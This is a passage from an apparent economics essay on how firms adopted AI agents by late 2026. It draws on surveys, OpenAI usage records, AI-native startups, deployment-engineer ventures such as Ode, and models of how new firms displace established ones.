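The evidence on established firms comes from surveys and company records, which can show what kinds of firm use AI but not reliably why. In *More than just plug and play*, a University of Cambridge study, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether well-managed British firms were more likely to use AI. They used two official surveys, one from 2020 that scored firms' management practices from 0 to 1 and one from 2023 that covered AI use. Because the management scores came first, AI use can't have produced them.

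In the main sample of 1,292 firms, those with higher management scores were more likely to use AI three years later, even after adjusting for size, industry, age, region and productivity. The effect is modest. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher was about four percentage points more likely to use AI, in a sample where roughly a third of firms did.

Coyle and colleagues then split the score into four parts. Tracking performance figures and setting targets predicted AI use, while practices for solving problems and managing staff had no clear relation to it. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the first two matter more. Still, they would plausibly help, since a firm that already counts how many invoices it pays late can tell whether an agent has reduced that number. Another possible explanation, which Coyle and colleagues mention, is that firms that monitor their staff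 closely want AI so they can monitor them more. Reviewing performance figures with workers is also one of the practices that older American factories dropped after adopting AI, so a firm may lose some of the capacity that helped it adopt AI in the first place.

The same management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment, and they predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. If the scores just reflected how good a firm was overall, they should have predicted the use of all these technologies. Coyle and colleagues conclude that AI makes unusual demands on management. They acknowledge that the difference may instead be due to AI being new when most of the other technologies weren't. Once a technology is mature, suppliers have made it simpler and firms can copy their neighbors, so even badly managed firms can use it.

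Half of the firms surveyed in both years said that AI did not apply to their business. The main analysis excludes them, which is reasonable because some firms have no use for AI. But Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that a firm with little absorptive capacity would give this answer whether or not it was true. If some of these firms could have used AI but knew too little to recognize it, the analysis omits the firms where a lack of knowledge mattered most.

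Records from OpenAI show a similar pattern among larger companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, with those that had not. The median buyer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-buyer.

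Buyers had also invested more in R&D and in their own organization before they adopted. Chatterji and colleagues measured organizational investment by adding up past selling, general and administrative costs and writing off a fifth of the total each year. In the full sample, a company with about 2.7 times as much of this investment per employee was two percentage points more likely to buy. When they left out technology companies and other research-heavy sectors, the estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The measure is also crude because it includes sales commissions and head-office rent.

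The figures are consistent with an effect of absorptive capacity, but also with simpler explanations. Large companies have departments for buying software, and OpenAI's salespeople have good reason to approach them first. Among the companies that bought the product, larger ones used it less per employee, so buying it is a poor sign of how much a company can absorb. Some companies counted as non-users may have been using a competitor's AI. Almost all of the recorded use was of ChatGPT and similar tools, not agents. All five researchers work for OpenAI or under contract to it.

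In the British data, firms that used AI were less likely to do or plan R&D than firms that didn't use it (about 41% compared with 46%). The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the firms, but it suggests that R&D is a poor measure of what a firm needs to know to use AI.

R&D on AI itself may be more relevant. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites a French study by Calvino and Fontanelli, which found that firms using AI were more productive mostly because productive firms were the ones that adopted it. The exception was firms that developed AI in-house. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this, since developing AI teaches a firm how to use it. But the French data are from before ChatGPT, and a firm in 2026 can buy an agent far better than anything it could develop.

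### When AI supplies the missing knowledge

The strongest reason to doubt this is that AI is itself a source of knowledge. Unlike the machine tools of the 1980s, which couldn't teach a manager lean production, an agent can explain how other firms process invoices. Given a year of a firm's records, it can also suggest what to automate and write the instructions. Pedota argues that AI raises absorptive capacity as well as requiring it, because it can search more widely than people can, find patterns in a firm's data and help spread knowledge between departments.

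Alibaba's customer-service assistant seems to have helped the lowest-rated staff most, presumably because it gave them knowledge their better colleagues already had. If AI has the same effect across firms, the weakest firms should gain most and the gap between firms should narrow.

The startup experiment is evidence against this, at least for the AI of 2025. The group that didn't see the case studies had leading AI models for ten weeks and could have asked them where else in the firm to use AI, but still found fewer uses. Either the founders didn't think to ask, or the answers were less useful than an hour with a good example. The agents of late 2026 are much better, and one that can read a firm's files might suggest uses without being asked. But someone has to give it access first, and a firm that thinks AI doesn't apply to its business has no reason to do that.

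AI can explain accounting rules, clean up a messy database and describe what FazeShift did, but it can't supply what only the warehouse staff know. A manager who can't judge the agent's work on invoices is no better able to judge its advice on how to reorganize them.

Both sides agree that AI raises γ, a firm's absorptive capacity, but they disagree about which firms' γ it raises most. In the example of Firms A and B, with 100 units of outside knowledge, AI might add 0.3 to each firm's capacity if it supplies missing knowledge. Each firm would then gain 30 units, taking Firm A from 80 to 110 and Firm B from 15 to 45. If AI's benefit depends mostly on what a firm already knows, it might instead multiply each firm's capacity by 1.5. Firm B would then gain only five units, but Firm A would still gain 30, so Firm A's results alone couldn't show which case was true.

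An experiment could distinguish between these two possibilities. Researchers would score established firms on their management, records and experience with AI, then give the same agent to a randomly chosen group of them. Some firms in that group would also get the kind of case studies that the startups saw. If AI supplies what firms lack, the low-scoring firms should gain at least as much as the others, and the case studies should add little. If AI depends on what firms already know, the high-scoring firms should gain more, and the case studies should help a lot. The researchers would have to measure money saved and errors made over a year or more, rather than count uses of AI, because a firm could use it often but badly.

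Researchers who test an AI agent should also test whether the firm using it has learned anything. They could plant mistakes in the agent's output and see how many the staff catch, once when the firm starts using the agent and again a year later. If the agent handles invoices well but the staff catch fewer mistakes the second time, the firm is getting more work done while losing its ability to check it.

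Repeating the British comparison would be a cheaper but weaker test. The official survey has run every three years, so a 2026 round would show whether good management still predicts AI use. If better AI is making up for bad management, that link should have weakened since 2023. It would also weaken if AI had become common, as cloud computing has, so the survey would need to measure what firms gain from their agents as well as whether they use them.

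## Ways around old routines: new firms, outside engineers and agents that learn the work

Agents could take over much of the work in an industry even if most of its firms never manage to change their routines themselves. New firms could win customers from them, or outside engineers could rebuild their processes. Agents could also become good enough to learn the old routines, so that nobody has to rebuild them.

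### How fast new firms could displace old ones

A profitable firm may never look for a better method, but it can still lose business to a firm that has one. Economists often describe this kind of selection with the replicator equation, which comes from biology. Let s be the market share of new firms built around AI, and let g be how much faster their sales grow each year than the sales of established firms. Their share then changes at a rate of:

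ds/dt = g × s × (1 − s)

The share rises slowly at first because the new firms are small, and slowly again near the end because few customers are left to win.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, which here are the new firms' sales divided by the established firms' sales, or s/(1 − s). The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rises by g every year. Going from a 1% share (odds of 1 to 99) to a 50% share (even odds) raises the log-odds by ln(99), or about 4.6. This takes about 15 years if g is 0.3 and less than five if g is 1.0.

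| Years | New firms' share if g = 0.3 | New firms' share if g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 17% | over 99% |
| 15 | 48% | over 99% |
| 20 | 80% | over 99% |

Both values of g are illustrative. The ratio of new firms' sales to old firms' sales grows by 35% a year with the smaller value and nearly triples each year with the larger one. In the slower case, new firms have less than 10% of the market for the first eight years, so an established firm could easily dismiss them.

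The table holds g constant, but established firms can learn from the new ones. Suppose they catch up fast enough to halve the new firms' advantage every five years. The new firms then never get beyond about 8% of the market if g starts at 0.3, but they still reach half of it in just over seven years if g starts at 1.0. An established firm whose routines are hard to replace catches up more slowly, which gives new firms more time to take its customers.

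Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) disputes an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that slow adoption would prevent rapid displacement of workers. The post accepts that old institutions change slowly but asks why new firms wouldn't leapfrog them. Statistics might show that few workers rely heavily on AI even while the firms employing those few take a growing share of sales.

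The post also mentions a good reason to doubt that selection is strong. Very productive firms have long coexisted with much less productive ones in the same industries, and strong selection would have eliminated the less productive ones. The post's own example unintentionally supports this doubt. One person used Claude to make charts that the post rates above anything from New Zealand's statistics agency, but a government agency doesn't close because someone else makes better charts.

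### What firms built around AI look like

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. Their main sample was 2,891 firms that went through Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, between 2020 and 2024. About a third had labeled themselves AI companies.

The AI-native firms were 25% smaller than the other firms and had about half a level less of hierarchy. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, and the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally. The difference in size was only 12% in a broader sample of venture-backed firms, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

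The smaller teams seem to come more from building AI into the product than from giving employees AI tools. Gamma, for example, sells software that makes presentations. A design agency needs people to discuss, draft and revise each presentation, but Gamma's customers do this directly with the software, and about 30 employees serve millions of users. Among firms that sell services, the AI-native ones were roughly 70% smaller. AI-native firms were also 2.6 times as likely to name tools such as ChatGPT in their job advertisements, but firms that did so were not noticeably smaller or flatter.

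These figures show that people can organize a new firm quite differently when it has no older routines. They do not show that such firms are displacing established ones, because Kim and Koning compared startups with other startups. Valuations also reflect investors' hopes. The cost advantage is probably smaller than the difference in headcount, since engineers and the computing that replaces other staff are both expensive. But the workforce records are from January 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

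Startups can also change quickly after they are founded. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that startups whose work was more exposed to generative AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. They also became more productive and grew faster. New firms created enough jobs to leave total employment unchanged. Early 2023 was a bad time for technology startups, and comparing them with less exposed firms may not fully remove that effect. Still, two quarters is much faster than the two decades GM needed to copy Toyota.

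### Founders who won't delegate

A firm with no old routines won't necessarily give work to AI. For *Delegating to AI*, Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. The firms had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold something that included generative AI.

Founders who used AI estimated how many more employees they would need to produce the same work without it. The average answer was 55% more, but the median was 17%, and the most common answer was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their firm's processes gave an average of 91%, compared with 24% where employees just used it when they liked. These are guesses about a hypothetical firm, and founders who had put effort into building AI in may be inclined to think it was worth it. Still, the gap suggests that building AI into processes matters even in a firm with 16 people.

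The researchers then asked founders how likely they would be to give the work of answering customers' questions to a person, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone. The average ratings were 42%, 74% and 39%. Among founders who thought AI was as good as a skilled person on about half of the questions, some would readily leave the work to it and others would not.

To see whether better information would change this, the researchers randomly showed founders either optimistic or pessimistic evidence about AI's performance. The optimistic evidence raised founders' estimate of how many questions AI could handle by about five percentage points, and their willingness to use AI alone by about four. Large differences remained between founders with similar beliefs. A founder may reasonably worry about angering customers or no longer hearing their complaints, so more delegation isn't always better.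 But if the founders of AI startups disagree this much, some managers of older firms will remain unpersuaded even if models improve.

If founders who delegate more to agents turn out to be right, their firms should grow faster and others will copy them. Established firms can't try as many approaches, because each has only one accounts department and is reluctant to experiment with it.

### What protects established firms

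A new pump manufacturer with an excellent invoice agent would still need a factory and would have to persuade chemical plants to trust its pumps. It would also lack the old firm's records of which parts fail after ten years. Processing invoices at lower cost is a small advantage by comparison. In banking or medicine, a new firm also needs a license before it can serve anyone. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, counts reputation and licensing rules among the things that change much more slowly than the technology.

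All of these lower g in the equation. The new firms may have much lower costs, but g stays small if customers can't easily switch or the new firms can't expand. Selection should therefore be fastest in work that needs little capital, no license and no long relationship, such as making presentations or writing simple software, and slowest in hospitals, utilities and government.

New firms can get around some of this protection by competing for one department instead of the whole business. An AI-native bookkeeping firm could take over the pump manufacturer's invoices without making pumps. That would remove the clerk's job without the manufacturer having to embed an agent, but the bookkeeping firm would still need to know about the valves by the warehouse door, so part of the routine would stay with the manufacturer.

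### Engineers from the AI companies

In May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic announced companies that send engineers into other firms to install AI. OpenAI (2026) said its OpenAI Deployment Company would start with more than $4 billion from investors and gain about 150 engineers and other specialists by buying the consulting firm Tomoro. Anthropic's partners were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as the kind of clients that could gain from AI but lack the staff to install it. Anthropic's new company took the name Ode in July, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*.

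Both companies describe much the same procedure:

1. A small team studies the client's work and looks for places where AI would help most.
2. The team and the client's managers choose a few processes to start with.
3. The engineers work inside the client to build and test a system, and connect it to the client's data, software and controls.
4. Employees start using the system, and the engineers help keep it running.

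Anthropic gives the example of a group of medical practices where clinicians spend hours a day on records, billing codes and insurers' approvals. The engineers would sit down with the clinicians, who know what takes up their time, and build tools that fit how the clinicians already work.

This should help with several of the obstacles that firms face on their own. The engineers look for improvements even where nothing has gone wrong, and they already know what agents can do. Private equity funds, which buy companies and try to make them more profitable, also have the authority to make several departments change at once. A fund that owned the pump manufacturer could order the warehouse to record deliveries every day. But employees may suspect that such an owner wants to cut their jobs, and so have a good reason to withhold what they know.

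The first results are encouraging but limited. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in The Information, reports that Ode was working with several dozen companies by November. Ode charged one of them, the risk-management software company LogicGate, a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less. This is a real change to a working process, but setup can still take three months, and there was no comparison group.

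The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building a tool to analyze credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined the project. The engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* describes the case, based on a Wall Street Journal report. The bank's staff knew about credit but not how to build with agents, so the case fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory well. However, BBVA has a reason to be positive because it is a founding partner of the Deployment Company. The tool is also still wrong a fifth of the time, so it needs someone who can recognize its errors.

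Another client of Ode, the garage-door company Chamberlain, expects $500 million a year by 2030 from cameras and software that act as a "digital doorman," according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). It had previously expected no more than $160 million. These are forecasts for a new product, so they are weak evidence of whether outsiders can change an old routine. Ode's work at two accounting firms is a better test. Engineers there are mapping how auditors work so that agents can do some of the auditing, but Parekh gives no results.

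Clients and engineers also find it hard to agree on how much an agent has helped. Le Fil IA reports that fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay partly according to results, although Ode would like more of them to. The two sides first have to agree on what to measure and how well the old process worked, which many firms apparently don't know beforehand. Ode therefore negotiates the payment terms after the client has signed, once its engineers have collected some data.

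### Too few engineers

The work is slow because it takes people. Ode had about 160 engineers in August, in teams of three, which makes about 53 teams. OpenAI's engineers spend anywhere from a few months to several years with a client. If an average project takes six months, Ode can complete about 107 a year. OpenAI's partners alone have stakes in more than 2,000 businesses. If 2,000 businesses each wanted five processes rebuilt, a company of Ode's size would need about 94 years. (The six months and the five processes are illustrative.)

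Both companies have grown partly by buying other firms. OpenAI's venture bought its second, Northslope, in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*), and now has several hundred engineers. Ode bought Casper Studios in August (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*). But buying a consulting firm mostly moves engineers from one employer to another. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that such ventures were still working out how to hire enough engineers.

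Anthropic promises $100 million to train 10,000 deployment engineers by the end of 2027, including staff from consulting firms and large companies such as Morgan Stanley (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). The course takes 12 weeks (Millward, *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*, 2026). In teams of three, 10,000 engineers could finish the same 10,000 projects in a year and a half instead of 94 years, so a shortage of engineers could ease quickly if 12 weeks of training is enough. A graduate who works for Morgan Stanley will already know something about banking, but a consultant who moves to a new client every six months has to learn how each one works.

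The engineers could also reuse what they build. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* reports that Anthropic's venture plans to develop "templates" that it can copy from one client to the next. LogicGate owns the agent that Ode built for it and has begun selling it to other companies, so they can adopt it without taking more of Ode's time. Reuse will work best for processes that are similar everywhere. AI also writes much of the code now, which leaves the engineers with the slower work of learning from clinicians what they do all day.

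### Agents that learn the old routine

If agents could learn a routine the way a new employee does, firms would need fewer engineers. An agent can already partly do this by using the firm's existing software, reading what people have written down, and remembering corrections.

Some agents can operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The pump manufacturer could give such an agent a login to its old accounting program and let it click through the same screens as the clerk, without connecting the program to anything. This saves months of technical work, but the agent sees only what is on the screens. The agent also gets the clerk's permissions, which may be broad because the firm trusted the clerk.

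Without written records of a firm's conventions, Bakal explains, an agent guesses, breaks a rule, is corrected and then breaks another. The failed attempts also fill up the limited amount of text the agent can consider at once, which can make its later work worse. Experienced employees end up spending their time correcting the agent.

The skills that Yahoo wrote for its agents are meant to prevent this. In Bakal's format, a skill contains the steps of a task, the tools to use, the rules that apply and what to do next. It can also include a "validator," a small program that checks the result against the firm's standards. For the pump manufacturer, a validator could block any payment to a bank account that changed in the past month unless someone had confirmed the change by phone. The agent couldn't override this check. But firms often leave such limits out. In a study Bakal cites of 2,303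 instruction files for coding agents, only 14.5% contained any security or governance rules.

An agent can learn from corrections what nobody thought to write down. Suppose the agent rejects the €400 freight charge, the clerk approves it, and the system saves the correction for next time. The correction records that the clerk approved this charge, but not why. A good agent would ask when else the exception applies. The clerk then has to explain the rule, which may never have been stated before.

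Rare exceptions take much longer to learn. If a problem comes up at random about once every two years, the chance of seeing it during six months of supervised work is only 22%. Agents have an advantage over human trainees here because they can work at many plants at once and share corrections. In six months at ten plants, they get as much experience as they would in five years at one, which raises the chance to 92%. This helps only if the plants have the same exceptions, as they probably would with something like a new type of fraud.

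An agent that learns from corrections will also learn habits that the firm might not want to keep. The truce depends partly on nobody writing these habits down, but the agent will store them where an auditor or a supplier's lawyer could find them. For example, if the treasurer always delays large payments at the end of a quarter, the agent will learn and record that too.

### Joining a firm like a remote employee

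One argument based on these abilities is that most of the friction will disappear once agents are good enough. Firms hire remote employees all the time without redesigning their processes. They give the new person a laptop, a login and a few colleagues to ask, and within a few months the person can do the job. Remote employees do all their work through messages, calls and software, which an agent can also use. An agent can also read every old email on its first day. Once one copy has learned the job, the firm can run a hundred more without the risk that any will resign.

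The argument is strongest against complementarity. AT&T had to change its telephones, numbers and bills because a mechanical switch could do only part of an operator's job. An agent that could do the clerk's whole job, including the call to the warehouse, would not require anyone else's work to change. On this view, today's friction arises mostly because agents can do only 80% of a job, and it should shrink as they become able to do more.

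An agent that learns the work would still lack the information people never record. Remote employees have this problem too, and they solve it by asking, so an agent could do the same. But colleagues answer a new employee partly because they will need a favor one day. They have less reason to help an agent that might replace them. Bryan expects workers to hide information from agents, as factory workers have long hidden from their managers how fast they could work. Others in the firm will try to influence the agent, because its decisions affect their careers.

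The problem of authority is harder to solve by making the agent more capable. Bryan lists five challenges in deploying an agent, from explaining the task to getting suppliers, customers and regulators to accept what it does, and considers the last the hardest. If an agent negotiates a 20,000-page contract, it is unclear who should sign it, because a person who can't read it would be taking responsibility for unknown terms. The other side also needs a way to know that the agent represents the firm. Others accept an employee's word partly because the employee can lose a job or a license, or go to prison.

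A firm can solve part of this problem by extending the agent's authority gradually, as it does with new staff. It might let the agent approve invoices up to €500, then raise the limit after six months without serious errors. But as long as a person has to approve the larger decisions, adding copies of the agent only lengthens the queue for approval. If ten copies each send a manager 40 decisions a day, and each decision takes five minutes to review, the manager has more than 33 hours of reviewing to do each day. The manager will then either hire reviewers or start approving decisions without reading them.

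Replacing one employee with an agent and changing nothing else also brings a firm only limited gains. Bryan compares agents with electricity and engines on farms. A farmer in 1885 could foresee an electric light in the kitchen and an easier drive to market. The larger gains came later, from tractors and water pumps, which needed new tools, mechanics and often larger farms. An agent that works exactly as the clerk did is like the kitchen light. It saves the clerk's wages, but the firm still orders, records and approves every €50 valve in the old way. Bryan therefore expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, "perhaps by many years."

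Bryan argues from history and offers no data on agents. The comparison with tractors is also weak in one respect, because an agent, unlike a tractor, can write the software it needs and draft a new process. That could shorten the wait considerably, though somebody in the firm would still have to agree to the process.

The AI companies' own spending suggests that agents can't yet join a firm the way a remote employee does. These companies have the best agents and know them better than anyone, yet in October 2026 Anthropic was paying to train 10,000 people to install them, and called such people the hardest talent to find. This is weaker evidence about the agents of 2028, and the companies also send engineers because close ties to a client help sales. The number of engineer-weeks needed to install an agent would be better evidence. If that number falls quickly as models improve, without more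 failures afterward, the remote-employee argument is probably right.

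## How far agents are embedded in firms at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, agents don't do a large part of the ordinary work in most firms. They would if they could already join a firm as remote employees do. About half of American employees use AI at work at least occasionally, but only a small minority of firms seem to have embedded agents in more than a few processes. Published figures range from 9% to nearly 90% because the surveys cover different people and measure different things.

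### From any use to embedded use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function, and a quarter of workplaces now do (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their own jobs, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the August results. The consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people in May and June what their organizations do with AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Genpact, an outsourcing and consulting company, asked 2,005 executives similar questions (Mills, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, 2026).

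| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's respondents | Their organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |
| US employees | They use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees | They use AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% |
| US workplaces | They use AI in any business function | 25% |
| US employees | They use AI at work every day | 16% |
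| McKinsey's respondents, revenue of $1 billion or more | Agents are past the pilot stage in at least one function | 40% |
| McKinsey's respondents, smaller organizations | Agents are past the pilot stage in at least one function | 22% |
| McKinsey's respondents | AI has had some effect on operating profit | 37% |
| US employees whose organization has introduced AI | They strongly agree that AI has transformed how it works | 14% |
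| Genpact's executives | Their company has completed a major change in how it operates | 9% |

The Census figure is much lower than McKinsey's mainly because it counts every workplace equally, and most workplaces are small. Suppose an economy has 90 workplaces with five people each and ten with 200 each. If 15 of the small workplaces and all ten large ones use AI, only a quarter of workplaces use it, but those workplaces employ 85% of the workers. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers, who may know more about their company's plans than about its daily work.

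Gallup's figures are better evidence of what ordinary employees do, because Gallup recruits people at random. About half of employees say their organization has introduced AI, and 14% of those strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. That is about 7% of all employees, though the figure is inexact because the question about transformation dates from May. In the same organizations, 65% of employees say AI has made them more productive. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how they collaborate. A routine consists largely of collaboration, so these employees have probably sped up their own tasks without changing the routine around them.

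McKinsey defined agents as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among large organizations, 40% had agents past the pilot stage in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about each function separately, the share ranged from 3% to 12% across organizations of all sizes. Adding up the shares for the eleven functions suggests that organizations with agents past the pilot stage have them in about three functions on average. An agent can pass the pilot stage before anyone has settled what it may approve or who answers for its mistakes, so the share of organizations with embedded agents is probably lower.

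The question about operating profit is harder to answer accurately. If the pump manufacturer's agent saves the clerk 80 hours a month and the clerk stays on the payroll, profit doesn't rise. The share of respondents who see any effect on profit was 37%, the same as in 2025, although the share of organizations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. Gains could still have grown at the firms that benefit, but the share crediting AI with at least 5% of profit and calling its value significant also stayed at about 6%. Many respondents were probably guessing. Only 15% of Genpact's executives said they had fully connected their AI spending to particular gains or losses.

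Firms seem to adopt AI faster than they predict, but it changes them less than they expect. The Census figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year, and only 14% now report that it did. The two surveys cover very different organizations, and firms may have chosen not to lay people off. Still, both results fit the idea that buying AI is easier than reorganizing around it.

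### The same agent inside and outside OpenAI

A survey can't easily show whether a firm makes little use of agents because of its routines or because it bought a worse product. Johnston and colleagues got closer to an answer by comparing three groups with access to the same agent, OpenAI's Codex: OpenAI's own staff, people at other organizations with business accounts, and individuals with personal accounts.

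The main measure was output tokens, the small pieces of text or code that a model writes. Johnston and colleagues calculated what share of each group's combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens came from Codex. The figures cover the days or weeks before June 11, 2026.

| | OpenAI staff | Organizational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens that came from Codex | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
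| Users who had used Codex at all | nearly all | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used at least one skill (a reusable set of instructions) | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Codex's 63.3% share of the text and code that organizational users generated came from only about one in six of those users. If all organizational users generated the same amount in ChatGPT, each Codex user would have to generate about ten times that amount in Codex to produce this share. Codex use was also concentrated within occupations. Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers at outside organizations generated, but only 26.8% for the average engineer. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

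The comparison comes close to measuring friction because OpenAI removed most of the usual obstacles for its own staff. They could use AI without limits, they knew the models well, and the company trained them and encouraged them to share what worked. If use depended only on what the agent can do, it should be similar across the three groups. Johnston and colleagues therefore think the organization around the agent matters too.

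The gap remains when people in similar jobs are compared, so most of it can't be explained by OpenAI's unusual mix of staff, many of whom are engineers and researchers whose work suits Codex. By March, the average engineer at OpenAI was generating more than 90% of their tokens in Codex. In departments such as legal and recruiting, the share reached about 75% by early May. Jobs with the same title may still differ, since a lawyer at a software company probably has more of the relevant documents in a form an agent can read.

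Price is harder to rule out as an explanation for OpenAI's higher use. An outside firm pays for what its staff use, directly or through a more expensive plan, while an OpenAI employee can leave five agents running without worrying about the bill. Some of that work may not be worth what it costs to run. OpenAI's staff also have a professional reason to try their own product, so 99.8% may not be the right target for other firms. The measure also counts tokens, so an agent that writes 10,000 useless lines raises it more than one that correctly approves an invoice.

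Some errors make outside firms look less advanced than they are. Johnston and colleagues could see only the use of OpenAI's products, so an engineer who asks ChatGPT questions but writes code with Anthropic's agent would seem to use no agent. OpenAI, which pays all the authors, also benefits if customers conclude that the product is ready and that they need to catch up. Outsiders can't check the underlying records. The gap between 99.8% and 63.3% is large enough that friction probably explains a good part of it, but its size is not a measure of friction.

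Low use of agents is hard to explain by routines alone, because individuals with personal accounts used Codex least, even though they have no manager to persuade and no truce among colleagues to disturb. Many probably had no multi-step work to give it, had never heard of it, or were content with a chatbot. If so, the same reasons must also keep some employees from using agents.

OpenAI's own use of Codex shows how fast adoption can change. In the second half of 2025, its departments looked much like outside organizations did in June 2026, with engineers using Codex much more than everyone else. Legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their tokens in Codex in January 2026. That share rose to about 20% by early April and to 75% within another month, while the company was running training sessions and improving the tool. But an employee can generate all of these tokens alone, without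 anyone deciding what the agent may sign or changing how departments work together.

These figures are six months old, and the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June. Outside organizations are probably further along by now, but most of them do not make the agent they are trying to adopt.

### Growth among firms that already have AI

Another set of OpenAI's records shows that firms use AI much more after they first buy it. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies with ChatGPT Enterprise together generated about seven times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Those that had bought the product by June 2025 generated nearly four times as many as they had that month, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

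Most of this growth came from ChatGPT, so it reflects wider or heavier use of an assistant. Six months after a company bought the product, its employees were using it mostly for tasks such as technical writing, computer work and drafting messages, which they can do without changing anyone else's job. Token use can also grow without any increase in work, because newer models may give longer answers to the same request.

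Use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated in early 2026 at companies that had bought it at different times. If the timing had depended mainly on firms adapting their routines at a steady pace, earlier buyers should have accelerated earlier. Chatterji and colleagues think something affected all customers at once. Better models or new features are the obvious candidates, which would mean that the product's limitations had been holding back some of the use.

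### What firms stopped and what they redesigned

Companies that started early have often cut back on the number of agents. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed managers at four companies that ranked near the top of Fortune's list for their use of agents. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents, then stopped because the count was a poor measure of whether they were helping. It now looks at whole business processes. Salesforce went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Andy White, who oversees Salesforce's use of its own software, said the company had tried to do too much at once.

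The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and relied on data that agents handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas, and the most successful so far prepares sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of a load depends on which by-products are in it. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and intends to extend the system to other product lines.

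Freeport-McMoRan's agents are embedded in the kind of work that the pump manufacturer wants to automate, and they are past the trial stage. But the company gives no figures for savings or errors, and after half a year the agents covered one product line. A price based on a load's contents may also be easier to put into rules than a freight charge that a buyer agreed to by email. Fortune chose these four companies because they were ahead, and Salesforce and Adobe also sell agents, so a typical firm has probably done less.

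In other firms, AI has helped individual employees but not the firm as a whole. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner for personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Brian Elliott, an adviser at the consulting firm that hosted the dinner, said that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. At a life sciences company, according to Genpact's technology chief, Sanjeev Vohra, scientists had their own AI tools for a year and found them useful, but products reached the market no faster. The company then replaced the tools with a shared agent that draws on about 10,000 laboratory procedures and that the scientists helped build and train. Vohra gave no results for the new system.

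Consulting firms' surveys describe the same pattern, but they rely on managers' reports about their own companies, and the firms sell help with AI. In Genpact's survey, 79% of executives said they had agents in production: 27% only in isolated uses, 32% in some functions, and 20% broadly across several functions. The study's lead author told Newsweek's Mills that some respondents may have counted chatbots as agents. Genpact also sponsored a Newsweek webinar on the subject, which Newsweek advertised at the top of Mills' article.

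A firm that sells help with AI gains if clients believe that their competitors already have agents and that most companies need help to profit from them. Genpact's results support both beliefs, since executives said that on average only 49% of their AI projects had delivered the expected value. According to Lazzaro, the consulting firm Deloitte reported that 74% of business leaders expect to redesign nearly half of their processes around agents within four years, while 16% feel prepared. The firms' commercial interest does not make these figures false. The low numbers are more believable than the high ones because executives have little reason to understate their company's progress, but they still depend on what each executive meant by "agent" or "value."

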